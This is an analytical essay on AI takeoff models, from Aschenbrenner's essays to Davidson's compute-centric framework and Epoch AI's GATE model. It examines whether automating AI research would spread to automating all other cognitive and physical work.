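# How AI takeoff models get from automated AI research to the automation of all tasks

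## The claim that automated AI research leads to the automation of everything

Forecasters use "AI takeoff" to mean a period in which AI systems go from matching people at some important kinds of work to far exceeding them at nearly all kinds. A takeoff model is an attempt to work out how long that period would last and what would drive it. Some are sets of equations that link computing power, research effort and the abilities of AI. Others are dated scenarios or economists' models of long-run growth, adapted for this purpose. In most of them, AI systems take over the work of AI developers, AI progress speeds up, and AI then becomes able to do almost everything else.

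For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities. Many in the field expect AI to surpass every earlier technological revolution, and Field and colleagues attribute this to the belief that AI can automate AI research and so start a feedback loop.

The last step of the sequence does not follow from the others. The feedback loop could produce an AI that is extraordinarily good at developing AI software and good at little else.

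### Aschenbrenner's claim and Good's definition

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the claim most plainly in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he concedes that robotics may take longer than other fields, and that regulation or social choice may slow the use of AI in medicine and law, but he does not think this changes much. Once models can automate AI research, he expects a feedback loop, with "the automated AI engineers themselves solving all the remaining bottlenecks to fully automating everything."

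The following chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, gives the reasoning. AI researchers read papers, think of questions, run experiments and interpret the results, all on a computer, so automating their work requires no robots or wet laboratories. Aschenbrenner estimates that the chips available by about 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, and that this workforce could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year. He considers the shortage of computing power for experiments the most serious obstacle, but still expects research to go ten times faster.

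Near the end of the chapter, Aschenbrenner lists the effects of automated AI research on other fields. He writes that the first automated researchers may have limitations that keep them from fully automating other work, but that automated AI research "will quickly solve these", making it possible to automate all cognitive work. He gives this claim one sentence, though he spends thousands of words on the feedback loop. He gives a fuller argument for robotics, which he regards as mainly a problem of machine learning algorithms. He thinks automated researchers would be well placed to solve it, and he allows for a delay of a few years at most.

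Aschenbrenner expects AI research to be automated early because the work is virtual. He adds in a footnote that staff at AI companies know the job well and have a strong incentive to train their models for it. But a company that trains its models hardest on its own job may well produce a system that is better at that job than at others. Aschenbrenner himself expects abilities to be uneven, and suggests that biology research might be harder to automate than AI research. So the claim needs an explanation of how progress would spread from AI research to other jobs.

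I. J. Good made an older version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Because Good starts from a machine that can do all intellectual work, his conclusion that it can design machines is true almost by definition. Aschenbrenner opens his second chapter with this passage but reasons in the opposite direction, from a machine that can do AI research to the conclusion that machines will soon do all work. Unlike Good's argument, this requires a spillover assumption, which is that progress made by automated AI research also yields AI able to do other kinds of work.

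### Three gaps

Three gaps separate automating AI research from automating everything. The first is between AI research and other cognitive work, such as drafting contracts, diagnosing patients or running a sales department. The second is between cognitive work and physical work, which needs hands or machinery. The third is between being able to do a job and being in a position to do it, since an AI that could do the job may lack a licence, customers or a factory.

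*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, defines an AI that automates all AI research and development as one that could stand in for any remote research worker at a leading AI company. An AI could meet this definition without being competent at other work, such as practising law.

Aschenbrenner's "drop-in remote worker" is closer to automating everything. It joins a firm like a new employee, learns how the firm operates, attends video calls, messages colleagues and works independently for weeks to finish a project. He expects it to automate every job that people can do remotely. Such a system can do cognitive work beyond AI research, but not physical work. It could prepare an architect's drawings and order the bricks, but someone else would have to lay them. Aschenbrenner makes the same point with haircuts, which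 people may still get in the normal way while the feedback loop runs.

A single industry can involve both cognitive and physical work, as computer chips show. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* separates three loops: AI writes better AI software, AI designs better chips, and AI and robots build more chips. The first two are cognitive work, though in different fields, while the third also needs robots.

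A system also doesn't have to cross the gaps in order. Aschenbrenner imagines rules that require doctors and lawyers to be human long after AI is better at both jobs, so AI would have the ability to do the work but not the economic reach. He also imagines an AI without a body that gains strategic power by hacking an enemy's armed forces to disable them, without doing any physical work.

### Tasks and automation shares

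Economists usually represent automation mathematically with task-based models, which treat a job or a whole sector of the economy as a bundle of tasks. Technology takes over some of these tasks, and people keep the rest. The automation share, f, is the fraction of tasks that AI performs. It ranges from 0, where people do every task, to 1, where AI does them all.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, combine the two kinds of worker in a compact formula for the effective labour of a sector:

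effective labour = (human labour)^(1−f) × (AI labour)^f

The same increase in AI labour can transform one sector and have little effect on another, depending on f. If AI labour grows a hundredfold and the number of people stays the same, effective labour grows a hundredfold when f is 1, tenfold when f is 0.5, and by about 26 per cent when f is 0.05.

Each sector has its own f, so f can be higher for AI research than for other work. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), for example, simulates an economy in which software research is fully automated and other sectors are 5 per cent automated. The formula does not specify how a sector gets from 5 per cent to 100, so the modeller has to add a rule for that or choose the values.

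### Effective compute

The most common rule ties automation to effective compute, which is the computation used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new training method reaches the same performance with half the computation, effective compute doubles on the same hardware. According to OpenAI figures that Forethought reports, the computation needed to train an image recognition system to a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, so the same chips provided 44 times as much effective compute for that task.

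Effective compute is appealing because it combines progress from many sources into one number. Aschenbrenner estimates that it grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-4. He also attributes large gains to what he calls "unhobbling", such as teaching a model to reason step by step or use tools, but admits that these gains are hard to place on the same scale.

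The qualification "on that task" matters because training efficiency has improved at very different rates on different tasks. OpenAI's figures imply that it doubled about every 16 months in image recognition, every 4 to 6 months in translation, every 4 months in the board game Go and every 25 days in the video game Dota. The estimates outside image recognition are rougher and cover shorter periods, so the exact ratios mean little. But because algorithms improve at particular tasks, putting all tasks on a single scale requires a judgement about how far gains at one count as gains at another. Tom Davidson makes that judgement in his takeoff model through the effective FLOP gap, which is the ratio between the effective compute needed for AI that can do all cognitive tasks and that needed for AI that can do 20 per cent of them.

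Developers can use a gain in training efficiency to train the same system for less money or a more capable one for the same money. Forethought calls the results efficiency improvements and capability improvements, and notes that the line between them blurs because developers can convert the former into the latter. The spillover assumption depends on this conversion, because cheaper copies of an AI researcher have no new skills, whereas a larger and better-trained system may have skills that its predecessor lacked.

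### How the feedback loop closes

Models of the loop itself rest on an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research produces ideas. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the version now common in work on AI. With S for the level of software and L for the number of researchers, it reads:

rate of improvement in S = δ × L^λ × S^(1−β)

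The constant δ is the productivity of a researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort and the difficulty of coordinating many researchers. If λ is one half, a lab needs four times as many researchers to make progress twice as fast. The exponent β is greater than zero and reflects how ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a fixed team adds the same absolute amount to software every year, so its percentage growth halves each time the software level doubles.

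With human researchers, L grows slowly. Now let AI do all the research. The amount of AI labour is the computing power C available to run it, multiplied by the efficiency of the software:

L = C × S

Substituting this for L gives

rate of improvement in S = δ × C^λ × S^(1+λ−β)

Software now appears on both sides of the equation, with an extra λ in its exponent. Better software lets the same chips run more researchers, who then improve the software further. With C fixed, percentage growth speeds up if λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. This ratio is the returns to research, r, which is roughly how many times software doubles when the cumulative research effort behind it doubles.

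Forethought illustrates this with a toy example in which one AI writes one research paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling instead needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the second takes 1.5 months and each later one takes three quarters as long as its predecessor. Mathematically, progress then becomes infinite after eight months, but real systems would hit some physical limit first.

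The AIs in this example only get cheaper to run. They never learn to write better papers or to do anything other than write papers. Forethought points out this simplification, and its fuller analysis includes capability improvements by converting them into equivalent efficiency gains. An improvement counts as a doubling of software if it raises the AI's cognitive output as much as doubling its efficiency would. Ord argues that when S stands for efficiency, the equation describes a "labour explosion" and does not model the growth of intelligence. He thinks it may serve as a lower bound, because the AI could always work on becoming more intelligent as well. Either way, the equation has no term for the share of legal or medical tasks that AI can do.

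### Elasticity of substitution

Even a large increase in the share of a sector's tasks that are automated may raise its output only slightly if the remaining tasks are bottlenecks. How much those tasks limit output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another.

Suppose a building firm needs design and construction in equal measure, and AI multiplies the supply of design by 100 while construction stays the same. In the formula economists generally use, with the two inputs weighted equally, output rises about thirtyfold at an elasticity of 2, because the firm can use extra design in place of some construction. At an elasticity of 1, which the formula for effective labour above assumes, output rises tenfold. At an elasticity of one half, output slightly less than doubles, and even unlimited design could not raise it beyond double. Whenever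 the elasticity is below 1, the scarcer input limits how far output can rise.

Aschenbrenner accepts that if 70 per cent of something is automated, the other 30 per cent soon becomes the bottleneck. But he argues that AI can completely automate AI research, which is a small part of the economy, so bottlenecks elsewhere do not stop the loop. He concedes that bottlenecks would slow partly automated AI research, and guesses that the last stretch might add a couple of years. His argument covers only the loop, and when the resulting AI is used in places such as hospitals and building sites, where people still do some of the tasks, the elasticity matters again.

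### What a spillover parameter would have to measure

To replace the spillover assumption with a number, a modeller would need to estimate, for each kind of work, how much a given amount of progress by automated AI researchers raises the share of tasks AI can do. If a tenfold gain in effective compute raised that share from 40 to 60 per cent in law, the figure for law would be 20 percentage points per tenfold gain. For nursing, it might be close to zero. If it were zero for all work other than AI research, the loop could run for years and produce only better AI researchers.

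The number would be useful only if it excluded progress with other causes. If AI gets better at law because law firms spent two years handing over documents and correcting its drafts, the automated researchers did not cause all of the improvement, and making them ten times faster would not speed up the law firms. The measurement would therefore have to hold constant what a field supplies, such as its data, its experts' time and its equipment, or else account for how much of that the automated researchers could obtain or do without.

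The spillover parameter needed here would also have to differ from what growth economists call a research spillover, the effect of progress in one research field on the speed of research in another. Better software can help chemists discover compounds faster even if they still do all the same tasks. The parameter would measure how many of those tasks the AI had become able to take over.

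## Effective compute as a single scale for all tasks: Davidson's takeoff model

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson 2023) ties automation in every part of the economy to a single number, the effective compute used in the largest AI training run. Tom Davidson wrote the report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He wanted to know how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them, which he calls artificial general intelligence (AGI). The research group Epoch AI coded the model and built a website where anyone can change the inputs (*An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*).

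### From one threshold to many

The approach comes from Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report. Cotra used comparisons with brains and trends in machine learning to estimate how many FLOP (single arithmetic operations) it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. In this framework, transformative AI is developed once the largest training run exceeds that requirement. Better algorithms count as an increase in the size of the run, as they do in effective compute.

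Cotra's median requirement was 10^35 FLOP for AI that would speed up economic growth about tenfold. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* raises this to 10^36 FLOP because AGI is probably harder to develop. The largest training run at the time had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

A single threshold leaves out everything AI does before reaching it. Davidson added a second one, for AI that can do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, and filled in the rest of the curve from those two points. In his model, AI that falls well short of AGI can therefore speed up the research that leads to AGI. This is one of the main reasons his median date for AGI was 2043, compared with 2053 from Cotra's framework.

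### How the model runs

The model moves forward in small steps of time. At each step it multiplies three quantities:

effective compute of the largest training run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Software is the efficiency of the training algorithms. Chip research raises the number of FLOP that a dollar buys, and investors supply the dollars.

The model then compares the result with each cognitive task's threshold, which is the effective compute needed to train an AI that can do the task. AI takes over the task once the largest training run has passed the threshold and there are enough chips to replace everyone who does it. If people write a billion emails a day, AI has to be able to write more than a billion equally good ones. The need for enough chips rarely delays automation, because a world that can afford such large training runs has plenty of chips to run the trained AIs.

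Automating tasks then speeds up AI progress. When AI can do half of the tasks in chip or software research, people can focus on the other half and do twice as much of it. AI can also do far more of its half than people did, though the human half limits how much this helps. For a share x of automated tasks, Davidson puts the gain in research output between 1/(1−x) and 1/(1−x)³, depending on how many AIs are running. That is 1.25 to 2 times at 20 per cent, 2 to 8 times at 50 per cent and 4 to 64 times at 75 per cent. The research improves software and chips, so the next training run is larger and passes the thresholds for automating more tasks. Automation elsewhere in the economy also helps, because a richer world spends more on chips.

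At first, human investment matters more than AI's contribution. Davidson assumes that the world "wakes up" when AI can readily automate 6 per cent of tasks. After that, the share of the world's chips devoted to the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a cap, and human effort in software research grows by 25 per cent a year. The *Takeoff speeds report* calculates when AI's contribution overtakes that of growing human effort. In a simplified version without bottlenecks, AI's contribution to the growth of research input is f times the growth rate of effective compute, where f is the share of tasks automated. If effective compute grows at 100 per cent a year, AI contributes more than the growth in human effort once f passes 25 per cent. With bottlenecks, f has to be somewhat higher.

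### Where the spillover assumption enters

Because the three quantities multiply, doubling any one of them (the budget, chip performance or algorithmic efficiency) moves the largest training run the same distance towards every threshold. So if automated AI researchers find a better training algorithm, AI gets closer to drafting contracts and diagnosing patients by the same amount as it gets closer to doing AI research. The model has no separate parameter for this spillover because the assumption follows from putting all tasks on one scale.

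Davidson illustrates the idea with a picture by the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which human abilities form a landscape and AI is a rising tide. Arithmetic and chess are already under water, while art and science stand on high ground. Tasks can differ in difficulty by any amount, but a single water level, which represents effective compute, determines which of them AI can do.

The assumption could be made explicit by adding an exponent, s, so that effective compute for work other than AI research equals physical compute multiplied by software^s. The model in effect sets s to 1. If s were 0.5, a hundredfold improvement in software would count as only a tenfold improvement for other work, and if s were 0, automated software research would not increase effective compute for that work at all. The exponent would matter most in a software intelligence explosion, where all the growth comes from software.

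One reason to doubt that s is 1 for every task is that training also needs data and environments to practise in. Davidson lists the model's omission of these as a limitation. He suggests that a fuller framework might have a gap that developers could cross with either more computation or better data, but notes that the supply of high-quality data does not double every one to three years as the other inputs do. Automated researchers might invent ways to train with less data, but the model does not account for this.

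The other reason is that if each AI is narrow and does its own task, passing a threshold means only that someone could train a system for that task. A company with an AI that is excellent at research would still have to decide to build an AI accountant, and then collect what it needs to train one. The *Takeoff speeds report* acknowledges that the model's mathematics fits best with many narrow AIs, although Davidson expects the largest training runs to produce fairly general systems.

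### The effective FLOP gap

Because the model places all tasks on a single scale of effective compute, the length of takeoff depends largely on the effective FLOP gap, which is the increase in effective compute needed to go from automating 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. Davidson's best guess is a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, though he considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

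Suppose that the remaining 80 per cent of tasks are spread evenly over those four factors of ten. Each tenfold increase in effective compute then automates another 20 per cent. If effective compute grows tenfold every two years, which is about what Davidson expects from human investment alone, automating all the remaining tasks takes eight years.

If AI research stays on that schedule but the thresholds for other work span eight factors of ten instead of four, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates another 10 per cent of that other work.

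| Effective compute (FLOP) | AI research tasks automated | Other cognitive tasks, gap of 10^4 | Other cognitive tasks, gap of 10^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^32 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10^34 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 10^36 | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| 10^38 | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 10^40 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When AI can do all AI research, it can do 60 per cent of other cognitive work, and effective compute must grow by another four factors of ten before AI can do the rest. That would take eight years at the old pace, but growth is faster once AI is doing the research. In a later run of the model, described below, effective compute grows by about ten factors of ten in the two years around full automation. At that speed, the remaining four would take less than ten months.

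So a gap 10,000 times wider may delay the automation of other work by less than a year. On a single scale, a wider gap only delays automation, and fast enough research makes the delay short. Tasks would stay permanently out of reach only if effective compute stopped growing. If it stopped at 10^38, for instance, people would still do a fifth of other work. An s below 1 has a larger effect in the same example. With s at 0.5, software alone would have to improve by eight factors of ten to cover the last four factors of ten in the gap.

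### The evidence for a gap of 10,000

Davidson calls the evidence weak, and it is also mixed. Comparisons between kinds of task suggest a wide gap. The *Takeoff speeds report* cites an extrapolation of how language models improve with scale, in which models solve the easiest benchmarks with four to five factors of ten less training than the hardest. Davidson lowers this to three because training methods have become more efficient, then adds two because jobs vary more than benchmarks do. He also compares AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft, with the language model GPT-1. The two models were similar in size, but AlphaStar took about 10,000 times as much computation to train.

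Comparisons between brains suggest a narrow gap. Davidson guesses from studies of brain volume that a brain 10 per cent larger adds 4.5 IQ points. By that rule, a brain ten times larger would add about 110 points, enough to raise an IQ from 45 to 155. If an AI model ten times larger needs 100 times as much compute to train, the gap is only a factor of 100. He calls this a heroic extrapolation.

The brain comparisons treat intelligence as a single quantity, and this assumes much of what the gap is supposed to measure. Davidson recognizes the problem and points out that a person with an IQ of 45 can't multiply seven-digit numbers in their head, but calculators can multiply them easily. Strengths like this may let AI do a fifth of all work long before it can do the rest.

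Practical obstacles to using AI are also a reason to expect a narrower gap. An AI that can write a presentation only from a plan in a special format may not be worth using until it can also write the plan. If most jobs are like this, AI will become useful for part of a job only shortly before it can do the whole job.

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an external reviewer objects to how Davidson combined these strands of evidence. The reviewer argues that progress within one field, such as Go, is weak evidence about the distance between the easiest and hardest tasks in the economy. The reviewer also argues that the comparisons with brains give lower bounds, so Davidson should use the largest of them rather than average them with the other estimates. If the hardest tasks need AlphaStar's kind of training, the reviewer adds, that penalty might add to the spread among language tasks,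 for a total of more than eight orders of magnitude.

The full report adopts Moravec's landscape, as the reviewer had recommended, and gives comparisons between fields more weight than comparisons within one. It still uses both, but acknowledges that comparisons within a field underestimate the gap. The reviewer seems right on this point, because the gap consists of differences between tasks, and evidence that ignores those differences can't reveal much about its size.

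### Separate curves for research and for goods and services

The model does make one distinction between AI research and other work. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* describes one automation curve for research on software and chips and another for producing goods and services. Davidson sets the training requirements for research slightly lower. He suggests that by the time AI can readily automate 20 per cent of tasks in the economy, it may already have automated 40 per cent of research tasks.

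The 40 per cent is an illustration, but with a gap of 10,000 and two curves of the same shape, it would require research thresholds about 14 times lower than the others.

The reviewer gives several reasons for expecting AI research to be automated first. Much of AI research is coding, where a computer can often check answers automatically, and benchmarks make progress easy to measure. The work needs little equipment beyond computers, and no industry has more incentive or skill to automate its own jobs. But research takes deep understanding and creativity, so it might be one of the harder jobs to automate. Davidson adds another reason to expect research first, which is that AI companies face fewer regulations and fewer wary customers when they use AI internally.

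These are all reasons to expect research to be automated early, but they are little help in estimating how much later everything else will follow. Both curves depend on the same effective compute, so any progress in research still brings AI closer to automating all other tasks.

The effect of widening the gap between the curves depends on which thresholds change. Allowing for the possibility that research is easier to automate cuts Davidson's median takeoff in the wider economy from about four years to about three. When research thresholds are lower, AI has already sped up research considerably by the time it can do 20 per cent of other work, so the remaining 80 per cent takes less time to automate. Raising the thresholds for other work instead would delay full automation, as in the table above. The claim that AI research is "much easier to automate than other work" could refer to either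 change.

### Which tasks the model covers

Davidson's broad definition of cognitive tasks includes everything a person could in principle do remotely and everything the brain does in a job that must be done in person. For a plumber, that includes looking at the leak, listening to the pipes, choosing a repair and deciding second by second how to move, but not the physical work of turning the wrench. Davidson weights each task by its share of the wages people earned in 2020, so 20 per cent of tasks corresponds to roughly $10 trillion of output a year.

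The word "readily" adds two conditions. It must be profitable for organisations to adapt their work so that AI can do the task, and they must be able to make these changes within a year if they prioritise them. The conditions don't require that organisations actually prioritise the changes, that regulators allow them or that customers accept the result. A hospital might therefore not be using an AI that could readily automate all of its cognitive work.

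Davidson's model leaves out physical labour. The *Takeoff speeds report* says a better model would have a second process in which robots take over physical work. In the current model, each task is assigned either to minds or to capital (machines and equipment), and AI can take over only the tasks assigned to minds. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGI with no additional capital would raise world output about sixfold. He puts the figure for chip research at about a hundredfold.

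The model also leaves out AI's effect on research in fields other than software and chips. AI therefore doesn't improve the design of robots in the model, and physical capital takes many decades to reach a doubling time of one year. Davidson thinks this is unrealistically slow, and expects billions of AGIs to design self-replicating factories much sooner. A result of 100 per cent from the model therefore covers only the first of the three gaps, between AI research and other cognitive work. *GATE*, introduced in 2025, applies the same link between compute and tasks to the whole economy.

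### The results of 2023 and a later update

Davidson and Epoch AI ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from ranges Davidson considered plausible. On the model's website, the median takeoff is 3.6 years and the median AGI date is 2045. In the June 2023 summary, they are 2.9 years and 2043. The middle 80 per cent of takeoffs in the summary last between 0.8 and 12.5 years, counting only runs in which AGI arrives before 2100.

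Much of the speed of takeoff comes from AI's contribution to its own progress. In the central scenario of the *Takeoff speeds report*, takeoff lasts 5 years, compared with 14 years if AI does nothing to accelerate research or the economy.

Davidson also varied the inputs one at a time to see which most affected the length of takeoff. The training requirement for AGI mattered most, followed by the effective FLOP gap. The next three were the loss of efficiency when many researchers work in parallel, the returns to software research, and how much easier research is to automate than other work. The strength of bottlenecks from unautomated research tasks ranked sixth, and the extent to which letting an AI think for longer can make up for a smaller training run ranked last. The top two inputs are the ones that place tasks on the scale, and both rest on rough analogies.

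*Takeoff speeds update*, a later rerun of the model on the forum LessWrong, shows how much these inputs matter. Based on Epoch AI's data, it raises the growth of effective compute from 2.5 times a year to about 12 times a year, which alone moves full automation from about 2040 to late 2034. It also cuts the training requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, and the two changes together bring the date to late 2028. Across several scenarios, the update gives a mean of 2030, with 2035 on conservative inputs and 2026, which is now almost over, on aggressive ones.

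The lower training requirement comes from an estimate that the AI systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks. The update says this figure is hard to ground in data, but supports it with tests by the evaluator METR. In one, leading models matched human researchers who spent about four hours on research engineering problems. The update then keeps Davidson's millionfold gap in effective compute between 1 per cent and full automation, and uses it to calculate the effective compute needed to automate the whole economy.

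The update uses evidence about AI research to lower the requirement for every other job by nearly four orders of magnitude. This is justified only if the requirements for other jobs fall by as much as the requirement for AI research. If the update had spread other work over ten orders of magnitude instead of six, the requirement for full automation would have been near 10^36 again, where Davidson started.

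### Odd effects of widening the gap

Davidson concludes that, for a given AGI requirement, a wider gap makes takeoff slower but brings AGI sooner. A wider gap lowers the 20 per cent threshold, so AI starts helping with research earlier. This follows from the model if everything else is held fixed, but whatever makes later tasks hard to automate might also make it harder for AI to substitute for people in research. If one widens the gap to 10 million, tightens the research bottlenecks and stops AI from compensating for less training with more thinking time, AGI arrives later instead.

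The model's code calculates every threshold from the AGI requirement and the gap, including those below 20 per cent, so a new estimate for the hardest tasks can also change the thresholds for the easiest ones. Suppose someone thinks the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more training than Davidson assumed, but leaves the 20 per cent threshold where it was. The AGI requirement rises to 10^39 and the gap to 10^7, and the thresholds change as follows.

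| Share of cognitive tasks AI can do | Requirement with Davidson's best guesses (FLOP) | Requirement after the change (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 |
| 10% | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 50% | 10^33.7 | 10^35 |
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 |

This lowers the compute thresholds for the easy tasks without any new evidence about them. Automation now reaches 6 per cent, the point at which people recognise AI's potential and investment surges, about two and a half years earlier. If the thresholds below 20 per cent automation stay fixed instead, the surge starts on its original date and takeoff lasts 11 years rather than 8.6.

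The *Takeoff speeds report* acknowledges the shortcut. It makes the distance from about 1 to 20 per cent half as long as the distance from 20 to 100, though Davidson's best guess was that the first is about as long as the second or longer. He chose the shorter distance because the longer one would often have implied that existing AI could already do well over 1 per cent of all work, which would be worth more than $500 billion a year, far above AI revenues at the time. He expected other shapes to change the results somewhat, but thought most of the effect came from the gap itself. A change in beliefs about the hardest tasks should not automatically bring forward the predicted automation of the easiest, although one can argue that if tasks lie close together above the 20 per cent mark, they probably lie close together below it too.

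New kinds of work cause a different problem, because the model uses a fixed list of tasks from 2020. If automation creates jobs that AI can't yet do, automating the whole list would not automate everything. Davidson grants that the objection has some force. He responds by treating a new job as a new use for an old task that people still do, assuming tighter bottlenecks, and including new tasks in the AGI requirement. But including new tasks would make the requirement depend on which jobs exist when AGI arrives, and therefore on the forecast it is used to produce.

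### Doubts about lags, validation and the scale itself

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer also questions how the model handles delays. Davidson accounts for the difficulty of introducing AI partly by choosing a smaller gap. The reviewer replies that a delay and a smaller gap may both shorten takeoff yet produce very different paths. Ever-faster growth requires the time between inventing an improvement and using it to shrink towards zero, which can't happen if rearranging the work always takes some minimum time.

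Davidson adjusted his final estimates for what the model omits. He made takeoff about 30 per cent longer in general to reflect delays and data gathering. But he also added about 10 percentage points to the chance that it lasts less than a year, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump. Trent Kannegieter later presented Davidson with five arguments for longer timelines, and published them with Davidson's encouragement.

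The reviewer thought a jump was more likely than Davidson did. For example, prompting a language model to reason step by step seemed to the reviewer to be a qualitative change that a measure of algorithmic efficiency could not capture. The reviewer also wanted the takeoff model tested against history, such as by starting it in 2012 and comparing its output with the next ten years of AI progress. Such a test would be more useful here if it tracked several kinds of work separately, because the model could predict the overall pace correctly but be wrong about how evenly abilities advance.

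A more technical objection is that Davidson's model multiplies software by hardware, which assumes that a new algorithm is worth the same multiple of computation, say ten times, at every scale. The reviewer cites measurements of two designs for language models, the older LSTM and the transformer, in which the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. Between 10^24 and 10^36 FLOP, it would grow by a factor of about 150. Three such advances would multiply to a factor of several million that Davidson's model misses.

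On this view, algorithmic progress helps more with harder tasks, which need larger training runs. The reviewer finds this consistent with OpenAI's data, in which training efficiency doubled at very different rates across tasks. If the pattern holds generally, better algorithms would help most with the tasks furthest up the scale, and s would be above 1 for them. However, the measurements only compare language models with each other, so they don't show whether an algorithm that improves AI research would help as much with other kinds of work.

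## Automation across the whole economy at once: the GATE model

Epoch AI released GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, in March 2025. It has a single automation curve for all the world's work, including physical work, whereas Davidson's model has one curve for AI research and a slightly later one for the rest of the economy. GATE puts Davidson's effective FLOP gap inside a standard model of economic growth, in which one decision-maker chooses how much of the world's output to spend on AI.

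*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) has three modules. The compute module turns money into effective compute, the automation module turns effective compute into tasks that AI can do, and the macroeconomic module turns those tasks into output. Part of the output then pays for more compute.

### From money to compute to tasks

Spending on chips, chip research or software research can raise effective compute. Better chip designs help only with chips bought afterwards, while better software makes every installed chip more useful. Buying chips quickly is expensive because the supply chain is hard to expand. Under GATE's default settings, each chip costs ten times its normal price if the world adds as much computing capacity in a year as it already has, and almost four times if it adds half as much.

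Some of the effective compute goes into training and the rest into running the trained systems. Letting an AI think for longer can partly make up for a smaller training run. By default this stretches the largest training run by a factor of about 300. With C for the stretched figure, the share of tasks that AI can do is

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C₀) / (log T − log C₀)

Here f₀ is the initial share, C₀ is the effective compute at which the share begins to rise, and T is the effective compute needed to automate all tasks. Below C₀ the share stays at f₀, and above T it is 1.

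The default for f₀ is 10 per cent. T is 10^36.5 FLOP, which comes from Cotra's biological anchors. C₀ is about 10^30.5 FLOP, roughly the size the largest training run would reach after ten more years of growth on trend. T is therefore six factors of ten above C₀, and each factor adds 15 percentage points to the share of tasks AI can do. That share is 40 per cent at 10^32.5 FLOP and 70 per cent at 10^34.5. Erdil and colleagues call the evidence for the gap between C₀ and T weak. The model's documentation, also by Epoch AI, doesn't specify which tasks come first, because the model orders tasks only from easy to hard and doesn't identify any of them as AI research or nursing.

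GATE also calculates how many AI workers the world can run. The easiest task takes 10^15 FLOP a year per worker, a figure based on software that recognises printed characters. The hardest takes 10^24, somewhat above an estimate for the human brain. Erdil and colleagues put the computing power available for running AI at the start of 2025 at 10^28 FLOP a year, enough for ten trillion workers on the easiest task but only 10,000 on the hardest. An AI newly able to do the hardest work would therefore make little difference until there were many more chips. This delay rarely matters in Davidson's model.

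### Who decides to invest

The macroeconomic module combines human and AI labour with capital such as buildings and machines. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, so the tasks that people still do limit output. By default, people whose work AI has taken over move at once to the remaining tasks, which eases this limit. With AI doing half of all tasks in unlimited quantities, effective labour would rise 5.8-fold if all displaced workers moved and 2.9-fold if none did.

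GATE uses a "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker that lets economists avoid modelling separate firms and markets. The planner divides each year's output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and the two kinds of research, and divides compute between training and running AI. It maximises the long-run value of people's consumption, discounting that value by 5 per cent a year.

The planner knows the whole automation curve in advance, including that AI will eventually do everything, so it starts paying for full automation in the first year. Davidson's investors have to see AI's potential first. Full automation would be very valuable, since the world pays about $50 trillion a year in wages. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, thought it was better than Davidson's at showing how money earned by AI pays for chip factories.

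### What happens to AI research

AI research has no automation curve of its own in GATE, and the equation for software progress contains no automation share:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × (spending on software research)^λ

This is the research equation that Ord uses, but its input is spending instead of a workforce. Erdil and colleagues chose spending so that they would not have to track human and AI researchers separately. A dollar in the model is a unit of world output, so research uses the same mix of human and AI labour as everything else. In effect, AI research is automated at the same pace as the rest of the economy, and AI does all of it only when AI does all other work too.

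GATE therefore reverses the usual sequence. AI takes over tasks throughout the economy, the world gets richer, and some of the new wealth pays for more AI research. Research in other fields doesn't speed up, because GATE holds general productivity constant.

The feedback loop through research is also weak. The default for λ is 0.14, so raising the software research budget a thousandfold, from $5 billion to $5 trillion a year, makes software improve only 2.6 times as fast. Erdil and colleagues get 0.14 by multiplying two numbers. The first is 0.4, an estimate of how progress on the chess program Stockfish responded to the number of people working on it. The second is 0.35, which converts money into researchers and accounts for extra spending driving up their pay. Without the 0.35 factor, a thousandfold increase would make software improve about 16 times as fast. Running more AI researchers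 would not push up salaries, so this factor ought to rise towards 1 as AI takes over research. GATE keeps it fixed unless the user changes it.

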